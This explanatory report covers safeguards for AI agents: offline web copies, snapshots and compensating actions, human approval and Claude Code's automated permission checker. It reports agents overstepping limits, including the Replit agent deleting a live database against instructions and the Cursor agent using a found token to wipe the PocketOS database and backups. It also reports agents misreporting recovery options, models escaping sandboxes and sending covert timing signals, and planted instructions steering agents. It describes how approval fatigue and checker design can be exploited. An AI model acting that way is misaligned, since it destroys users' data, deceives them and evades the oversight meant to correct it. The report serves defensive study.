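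In July, OpenAI said that stricter controls would come "at the cost of research velocity". In August, it described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI did not separate the effects of confinement from those of its other new safeguards, which included more monitoring and alignment testing. Part of the delay came from rebuilding systems already in use, so a company that starts with strict isolation might lose less time.

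OpenAI's new design addressed the weakness exposed in July by removing shared services that might be vulnerable, reducing standing privileges, and arranging network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. The design resembles Lampson's rule about called programs, with extra layers of protection in case one fails.

On September 20, another in-house model got online during training. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a misconfigured server. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until October 1. On October 23, it announced that models in frontier training would no longer have live access to the web.

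Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access during tests because someone had accidentally given them an internet connection, so they did not technically escape. Two outside organizations that tested OpenAI's models also found activity beyond the intended boundaries, which OpenAI (2026) attributes to both the test setups and the models' growing abilities. For most companies, a wrong setting is probably a more common danger than a model that escapes a correctly configured sandbox.

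OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process). Constantin reports that some agents escaped from the virtual machines and others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. These timing signals are a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including Docker's Moby and the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for the hidden signals. It said the agents had found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

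### Research with an offline copy of the web

OpenAI's models now search and browse a cached copy of the web during frontier training. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026) adds that the company uses simulated versions of the internet.

An agent can still do much ordinary research with an offline copy of the web. It can look up documentation, read papers and follow links, provided the copy contains the pages. Nobody has to approve each site in advance, even when the agent goes from a paper to its dataset and then to a complaint about the measurements. Page requests go to the company's own copy, so text in a web address doesn't reach an outside server. A cached page can still contain planted instructions or even an exposed password, but the agent can't use the password on the live service without another outside connection. Researchers can also repeat a run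 with the same pages, which is often impossible on the live web.

The agent can't use anything that the copy omits. The complaint about the dataset might have been posted the day after OpenAI saved the page, or on a site that nobody saved. A copy of a search form doesn't include the database behind it. The agent also can't sign in to a service, ask a person a question or check whether a website is working now. Simulated sites can let it practice some of these actions, but they return only what their designers built. That may be enough for training, because the aim is to teach a model how to do research and the answers need not be current, but a research agent working for a user often needs current answers.

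Offline search is also useful outside training. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes an option that uses indexed and cached pages instead of a live search, for organizations with strict rules on data. But OpenAI has not imposed the training rule on its customers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes training from customer use partly because models in development may not have completed their safety training.

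Some people at the leading AI companies had thought it nearly infeasible to train models without the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating data centers from the internet would mean placing research teams inside them. He doubted that the safety benefits were large enough for one company to accept that burden alone. OpenAI's less drastic change removed the models' live web access but kept some outside connections, which also need protection. Constantin reports that tests still need these connections, both to run and so that people can watch the tests.

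An offline copy suits work that produces an answer, a trained model or a proposed code change. It is not enough when the agent's job is to change a live system. In the payment job, the agent can test the repair on the copied database, but the agent or someone else must still charge the real customers to collect the missed payments.

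## Making actions reversible

In the payment job, the repair eventually has to leave the sandbox and run against real customers. The owner can still limit the harm by making sure someone can undo what the agent does. The agent is still allowed to delete a table, but when somebody notices, they can restore it. As with a sandbox, nobody has to predict which commands are harmful.

*Help! My coding agent can run code* defines an operation as dangerous if undoing it is expensive, slow or impossible. By that definition, sending a polite email to the wrong customer is more dangerous than running an untested script on a disposable copy.

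### Degrees of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by how easily they can be undone. Some actions change nothing, and some have an exact inverse. Others have only a compensation, a further action that makes up for the first at some cost, such as cancelling a hotel booking for a fee. The rest can be neither undone nor compensated for. The examples below run roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

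| Action | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file under version control | Restore the saved version | Nothing, if the developer had saved the latest work |
| Deleting a database table | Restore a backup | The loss of every change since the backup |
| Spending money | Ask for a refund | Fees, or the whole sum if the seller refuses |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read it |
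| Revealing a password | Replace the password | Whatever someone did with it in the meantime |
| Revealing customers' personal details | None | The disclosure |

An action's place in this ranking depends on the circumstances. Deleting a table belongs near the bottom if there is no backup, and so does loading a web page if the request leaks confidential text.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) treats an action as reversible only if it can be undone within a budget k. In the strict version, even the worst possible outcome must be undoable within k. Suppose restoring a deleted table usually takes ten minutes but takes two days if the backup is damaged. With a budget of one hour, deleting the table does not count as reversible. An agent could take actions that fit the budget on its own and ask a person about the others.

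### How often agents take irreversible actions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' use of Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. One example is sending an email to a customer.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude also judged each call without seeing the rest of the session, which can hide a loss that takes two steps. For example, if an agent deletes a backup and then the original, each deletion can look recoverable on its own because Claude may assume the other copy still exists. Some of the calls probably came from tests with nothing real at stake.

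The sample also counts calls rather than tasks, so it gives extra weight to programming jobs with hundreds of small file edits. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 500 calls would take four irreversible actions on average. Other kinds of work involve more irreversible actions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) examined 38,452 recorded runs from two benchmarks of customer service and office tasks and found that 22% of tool calls had external effects, such as payments, deletions and messages. Many of those effects are reversible, so the two figures don't conflict, but 0.8% is a poor estimate for an agent that mostly issues refunds.

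### Undoing changes to files and databases

Most coding agents can already undo changes through version control, which restores any version of a file that a developer has committed to the project's history. It can't restore files outside the project or changes that nobody has committed yet.

Those gaps are common in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome was known, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took considerable effort, and 40% caused some permanent loss. People seldom report mistakes they fixed quickly, so these figures probably overstate how often damage is permanent. But 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project, which the project's version history can't undo.

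A snapshot covers more, because it records a whole disk at one moment. Copying the disk would be slow, so many file systems use copy-on-write, which writes any block changed after the snapshot to a new place and keeps the old block. The snapshot takes almost no time to create and uses extra space only for later changes.

Undoing an agent's actions sometimes requires restoring the memory of running programs as well as files. If the owner restores only one, a program may continue with data in memory that no longer matches the disk. *DeltaBox* (2026) compares several snapshot methods. Snapshots in Btrfs, a copy-on-write file system, take 10 to 100 milliseconds but save only files. Snapshots of a small virtual machine take 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds and save the memory of running programs but not the files.

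Other mechanisms give people a chance to stop a change before it takes effect:

- A dry run reports what a command would change without applying it. It can miss effects that depend on what other programs do later.
- A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.
- A staging copy holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until someone accepts them.
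- Delayed deletion hides the data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period.

Zhong and colleagues combined staging with snapshots in a file system called YoloFS. It shows the agent which files each command changed and lets the agent go back to an earlier state. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the job, but they were still in the staging copy, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and needed fewer responses from the user.

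Undo helps only if someone notices the damage while the old version still exists. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that copies the project before a risky command, restores the copy if the command reports an error, and otherwise discards it. If a command deletes the wrong folder without reporting an error, the system discards the only copy that could restore it. The copying also lengthened a software installation by 39%, from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, although Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%.

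### What the system has already sent out

Restoring a computer to an earlier state doesn't undo its effects on other people. Researchers in fault-tolerant computing call this the output commit problem. Suppose a cash machine crashes just after paying a customer and restarts from a record saved a minute earlier. The record shows no withdrawal, but the customer has the money. The usual remedy is to delay each output until there is no chance the system will need to return to a point before it produced that output.

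*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action on local data, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems.

When a system can't hold back an output, it may be able to compensate for it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's *Sagas* (1987) introduced a general method for database jobs that ran too long to be a single transaction. A saga divides the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁.

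An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car can use compensating actions. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveler may still owe a cancellation fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. If the agent has already emailed the itinerary to a client, no compensating action can make the client forget it.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) combines compensation with delay. The system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until every reservation has succeeded. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, it sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This depends on developers labeling actions correctly, because the system sends email immediately if it is marked as reversible.

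*Atomix* also reports a test on 30 customer service tasks, with 30% of tool calls made to fail at random. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, while most of the alternatives completed 7% or fewer. But restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work completed 53%, and that difference may be due to chance. The stronger case for Atomix is that it can hold back an email, which a checkpoint cannot do.

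Holding outputs until the end also lets a system examine them together. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could leak the key. Their system, *Cordon*, keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, records which results came from which sources, and checks the whole chain before releasing anything. It stopped the harmful effect in all 45 of the team's risky workflows, compared with 14 for rules modeled on existing defenses. The team built those workflows around the kinds of violation *Cordon* tracks, so the perfect score is probably a best case.

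An outbox suits work whose outside effects come at the end, because the agent can't receive a reply to a message that hasn't been sent. *Atomix* gives the agent a placeholder showing that the email is queued. That is enough when the agent is emailing an itinerary, but not when it is asking a colleague which server to restart. Debugging often needs real responses partway through, and releasing a repair may be the only way to find out whether it works in production.

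### A database migration

A migration changes the structure of a database that is already in use. Suppose the company with the failing payment job asks an agent to move customers' card details from the customer table to a new one, so that the finance report no longer blocks payments. The new table can hold several cards per customer instead of one.

1. The agent restores last night's backup as a separate copy and runs the migration there. A few records fail because they lack an expiry date, so the agent corrects its script. If anything else goes wrong, it can throw the copy away.
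2. The agent does a dry run on the live database by running the script inside a transaction and then cancelling it. PostgreSQL allows this for most structural changes. MySQL commits such changes automatically, so the same "dry run" there would alter the real database.
3. At 1:00 a.m., the company stops all programs from writing to the database and takes a snapshot.
4. The agent runs the migration and checks that every card has arrived. Nobody else has written anything, so restoring the snapshot would still undo all of it.
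5. At 1:10 a.m., the company releases the new version of its software and lets customers and programs write again.
6. At 9:00 a.m., an employee finds that some invoices show the wrong card, and the company wants to roll back.

A full undo is no longer possible after the first new write, at step 5. *Rollback-First Remediation*, a blog post by Zof AI, which sells repair software, calls data written while a change is live "the silent killer". Restoring the 1:00 snapshot would erase every order and new account from the following eight hours.

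The rollback would also erase the record of the payments that the nightly job collected at 2:00, but the customers' banks would still have charged them. If someone then reran the job to fill the gap, the company would charge those customers twice. Even a rollback that works perfectly can therefore cause new harm when it doesn't undo effects outside the system.

The agent could instead write a reverse migration that moves the cards back and keeps the new orders. But the old table has no place for a second card, so customers who added one overnight would lose it. Engineers often avoid this by keeping the old columns for several weeks and writing every change to both places. If they don't offer the second card until they are confident in the new table, they can switch back to the old software with little loss, but neither method reverses the payments.

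### Agents that undo their own repairs

*STRATUS* applies undo to live cloud systems. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that find and repair failures without a person. The system measures how bad a failure is with a severity score

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w set their relative importance. Each attempted repair then follows the same procedure:

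1. The system records the current state and its severity.
2. One agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a faulty program version and severity rises from 15 to 30. The undo agent brings severity back to 15. The system refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

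With GPT-4o, *STRATUS* solved 9 of 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud. It solved 2 when limited to one attempt, and 3 when allowed more attempts but no undo, because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that undo makes an agent more useful as well as safer. On a second benchmark, *STRATUS* solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight of the 18, however, it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, and many real faults would not.

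The guarantee covers only what the severity score measures. A repaired payment job might charge people twice without setting off any alerts, and the system would keep the change. Severity can also rise during a repair, as in another example where it goes from 15 to 22 while the agent stops a service to upgrade it, then falls to 11. The system counts this as a success, but undo can't recover the requests that failed in the meantime. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside systems may need more than a simple reversal.

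### A budget for irreversible losses

Irreversible actions that are each small enough to accept may be unacceptable in total. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulate a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company will accept $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. When a supplier's price alert prompts all the agents to buy at once, every order is within its agent's limit, but the total far exceeds what the company will accept.

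Their irreversibility budget is a shared account for all the agents. Before each action, software that the agents can't alter estimates the loss that would remain after refunds and cancellations, and deducts it from the account. To be cautious, it uses a loss that only 5% of orders would exceed, which is 52% of the price in the simulation. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, so the budget covers 32 such orders and the 33rd is refused. The company recovers 75% of the price on average, so those 32 orders would actually lose it about $120,000.

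Without the shared account, losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4; with 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. With the account, no run exceeded the limit. The budget also blocked 86% of the orders during the rush, and once it was spent, routine purchases had to wait until the next period. Under a simpler rule that stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the limit, losses still grew to 2.2 times the limit when loss reports arrived late.

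The limit can fail if actions are priced wrongly. When agents in the simulation falsely labeled final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. When the price alert also made orders harder to cancel, and the company recovered only 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Such shared causes seem realistic. In the benchmark records that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined, a single planted instruction led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

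The budget works best for purchases and refunds, which have a known value. For a shell command, the software would have to estimate the loss from a program whose effects it can't predict. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge unfamiliar actions at the highest rate that might apply, which is cautious but could use up a coding agent's budget within minutes.

### When recovery fails

Recovery depends on more than having a backup. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, despite his instructions to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

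Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and given up. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent gave a false account of what had happened, including invented recovery steps, in 11% of the reports where they knew how it reacted. The owner should therefore check the storage system directly to see what can be recovered.

The second deletion also destroyed access to the backups. It happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the database was deleted on April 24, 2026, by Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

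Railway's own account is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume in production. Three safeguards failed to stop it:

- The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower ones, but Abdelwahab concedes that its design did not make the right choice obvious.
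- A person who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately.
- The same request also deleted the volume's backups, or at least made them unavailable to the customer.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Railway first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, but by April 27 it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The recovery presumably relied on the disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site in case it loses a data center. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and it now also delays the deletion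 of backups.

A narrower token would have prevented this deletion, but an agent that maintains the production database may need permission to delete volumes. In that case, the backups have to survive even if the agent deletes a volume. The owner can keep them under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach, and delay deletions by a period that the agent can't shorten. The owner also has to practice restoring the backups, to find any that are incomplete before an emergency.

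## Approval by people

Backups can't reverse some actions, such as charging a customer or emailing a client. A company can let an agent keep its general-purpose tools and prepare these actions, but have a person approve them before they take effect.

A person can approve single actions, a plan or a finished result. With per-action approval, the agent stops before each command that might do harm, and the user allows or refuses it. With plan approval, the agent writes a plan, and the user edits or accepts it before the agent starts. Approving a finished result is possible only if the agent can complete the work without affecting anything real, for example in a sandbox or a staging copy. A person then inspects the work and decides whether it takes effect, as developers do when they review a pull request.

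Each form of approval exposes different mistakes. If the agent repairing the payment job meant to move the finance team's report to another hour, its plan would probably show that. A wrong amount in the list of customers to charge would show up in the finished result. If the agent sent customer records to an outside server during its investigation, neither the plan nor the result would reveal it, and only someone checking the individual actions could stop it.

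### Approving each action

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 account, and 97% according to its August account. Anthropic attributes the high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will accept 99.5% of prompts. A test of how often people miss dangerous commands has to include commands already known to be dangerous.

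Anthropic published the results of such a test in August. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

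The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated permission checker, an AI model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap between them was as follows:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker stopped alone. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

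The study has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. The vendor ran the study for Anthropic, which used the results to justify making the automated checker the default on most plans. The comparison also counts only misses, so a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The commands were also plainly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch. Many incidents in Anthropic's log involved ordinary commands that went beyond what the user wanted, and users have an advantage in catching those because only they know what they meant by the request. The study is therefore strong evidence that people who click through prompts provide little protection, but it doesn't show how well a careful engineer would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production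 infrastructure.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

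Yan's participants had an easier job than the testers. They had only 18 prompts to answer and no code to write in between, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope. Each prompt also described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount.

A coding agent's approval prompt usually shows a command, but a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script contains. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files.

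Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts off, and that this becomes more common as users gain experience. It also found that 62% of users had either turned prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the user had approved actions automatically.

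### What developers report

Poor checking of actions does not seem to come from general carelessness. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference may be due to chance.

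The survey covered seven kinds of action. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful about approving agents' actions. Among them, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

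The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the researchers rejected about two-thirds of the submissions, many because people had finished too quickly. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be sensible. The survey shows where people pay attention, but not how many harmful actions they approve.

People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than the tester study suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved them by default. One interviewee explained the temptation to approve everything: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

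However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. If that is true, people already sort actions by consequence, and a system could help by asking only about those with serious consequences.

### When more prompts make an agent less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how asking a person about more actions can let more harm through. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching the next one is

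r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer catches half the dangerous actions after 50 reviews and only a fifth after 65. Turan applied this to 125 mostly difficult actions. When the reviewer saw all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though the filter let some dangerous actions pass without review.

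An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, 50 routine actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success when the filter sent most of them to the reviewer.

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is especially optimistic, since the paid testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, and reducing the number of prompts would not be enough to solve it.

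Another part may be that the reviewer has not followed the work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more industrial automation does, the less its operators practice the skills and follow the details needed to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. An engineer who has done the debugging knows why the next command is necessary, but someone who approves an agent's two-hundredth command may have read none of the logs that led to it.

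### Approving a plan

With plan approval, the user approves the agent's whole plan at once instead of approving many actions separately. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that the company introduced it in Claude Code because users sometimes stopped paying attention to repeated prompts. The user can still interrupt the agent while it carries out the plan.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may review plans better, or there may just be more in a plan to disagree with.

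Review is likely to be better when the user sees the plan before the agent starts, because the request is still fresh in mind and the user can judge the plan without decoding a command. But a user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or takes too long.

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that such disagreements are common. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

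The rejection rates don't show how well people catch harmful steps in plans. To test that, researchers could plant a harmful step in some plans and count how many people object, as the vendor did with commands. Until then, the 39% is better evidence that plan approval catches misunderstandings than that it catches dangers. Catching misunderstandings is still useful, because they lead to many out-of-scope actions.

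A plan also leaves out much of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later behavior. That assumption is safer when each step is small. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of everyday assistants, people could edit the plan, and the agent then turned each main step into a single action. A coding agent may need 50 commands to "fix the failing test", and it may read a planted instruction halfway through.

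The timing of approval also matters. At the start of the payment investigation, the agent could honestly propose little more than "find the cause, fix it and charge the missed customers". The engineer would learn more from a second plan, written after the agent had found the locked table, and could then choose between changing the payment job and asking the finance team to move its report.

### Approving a finished result

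Reviewers of a finished change can inspect the actual code or message instead of predicting what a command will do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to private data without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may simply be more likely to inspect diffs.

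But agents can produce more code than people can read. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. It is reasonable to ask someone to review a small repair to the payment job, but not a rewrite of the whole billing system, unless the agent divides it into parts that people can test separately.

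Reviewing the result also misses harm done along the way. If the agent reads a password or sends data to a website, the finished code may contain no trace of it. A log of the agent's actions can reveal this, though usually only after the data has gone, and only 20% of the developers surveyed kept or audited such a log.

### Staged approval

A company can combine these forms by sorting actions according to their consequences. The agent can take reversible actions without asking if they stay inside a sandbox or a system with working backups. It needs a person's sign-off to release code, delete important data, spend money or disclose information. The most serious actions need sign-off from two people. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which low-risk actions proceed, risky ones need approval and others are forbidden.

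For the payment job, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading copied logs, editing code and running it on a copy of the database | Nobody, because the agent may proceed |
| Releasing the repaired payment job | Two engineers, who see the changed code and the test results |
| Deleting an old table of card details | One engineer, after checking that a backup works |
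| Charging the missed customers | One person, who sees every name and amount; two if the total is large |
| Sending a log to the payment provider | One person, who checks it for customer details |
| Deleting the backups | Nobody, because the agent may never do this |

The sign-off should be part of the system that carries out the action, not a rule on the text of shell commands. If a release system blocks any change that lacks two engineers' signatures, the block works however the agent phrases its command. The agent must also have no credential that lets it bypass the release system.

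People will disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Real engineers at a company could easily differ as much. It is better for a team to agree on the categories than to leave them to whoever is using the agent.

### A session of 500 actions

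If a person has to approve every action in a 500-action session, at 20 seconds each, the approvals take nearly three hours. The testers' catch rate had fallen to about 5% by the 50th decision, and 450 of the 500 decisions come after that point.

With staged approval, the number of sign-offs depends on how many actions have lasting effects. If 0.8% of all actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, the session needs 4 sign-offs. Approving the plan and reviewing the finished work bring the total to 6 decisions. If two of the irreversible actions also need a second person's approval, the session needs 8 sign-offs. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of the 6 decisions and finish in an hour.

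Other work requires people to make many more decisions. At the 22% rate of external effects that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found in customer service and office tasks, a session of the same length would need 110 sign-offs. The company would then have to approve small refunds automatically or group similar actions for review. A reviewer can check 300 missed payments more easily in one list, with a total and any unusual amounts marked, than in 300 separate prompts.

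### Making each approval count

People can still make poor decisions when they have few to make. Yan tested something close to staged approval with another group of participants, who could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with about 60% for participants who were asked to approve every action.

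Most of the difference came from actions that people approved when asked. It is unclear why they approved so many, and the simulated day involved no real money or data. But the result shows that "ask" only postpones a decision. Forbidding an action is safer when the agent has no legitimate need for it. In Yan's test, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked every out-of-scope read without stopping any required work, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

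When an agent may legitimately need to take an action, the reviewer has to know what it will change, whom it will affect and whether anyone can undo it. A request to charge customers should therefore show the names, the amounts and any earlier successful payment, so that the reviewer can spot a double charge. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action, but the agent did something different, so the system must ensure that the agent does exactly what the reviewer approved.

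The reviewer also needs a way to refuse a whole approach as well as a single action, a distinction Salerno and colleagues recommend making. If an engineer stops an overeager agent from deleting a table, the agent may try to empty it instead. The refusal should cover the effect the engineer objected to, however the agent tries to produce it.

Requiring a second approver helps most when both people check independently. If each catches 60% of harmful actions, as in Yan's simulation, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. At the testers' early rate of 17%, two people would catch only about 31%. Real pairs will usually do worse, because the second reviewer may trust the first and both may misread the same unclear prompt. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before learning what the first decided.

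A company can test its own reviewers with the vendor's method, occasionally replacing a request with a harmful one that cannot run and counting how many reviewers refuse it. If they approve most of these harmful requests, the company should not count their approval as a safeguard.

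## Automated permission checks and monitoring

A company can hand most approval decisions to software instead. A permission checker, usually another AI model, allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. A trajectory monitor judges the agent's whole sequence of actions, often while the agent keeps working. Both are meant to stop the agent from using a general-purpose tool for something the user did not authorize, without taking the tool away.

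Permission checkers are already widely used. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, which relies on such a checker. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have similar modes.

### How Claude Code's checker works

Most of Claude Code's actions never reach the checker. Tools that only read files or search text run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder. A user's own narrow permission rules also stay in force, but auto mode ignores broad rules for shells and interpreters because they would let the commands that can do the most damage skip the checker. Anthropic concedes that its list of these broad rules will always be incomplete.

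The checker judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and tasks that the agent passes to other agents. Suppose the agent wants to delete a branch on a shared server:

1. Claude Code holds the command and gives the checker a record of the session. The record contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or explanations, or anything its tools returned.
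2. A fast filter answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs.
3. If the filter blocks the command, the model receives the same record again and reasons before it answers. It compares the action with a list of forbidden categories, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
4. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.

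After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The record omits the agent's own words so that a false claim in them, such as that the user had already agreed, can't cause the checker to make a bad decision. It omits tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive there. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the checker receives the attempt, which the user never requested, but not the instruction. Anthropic tried including both kinds of text, and the checker did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

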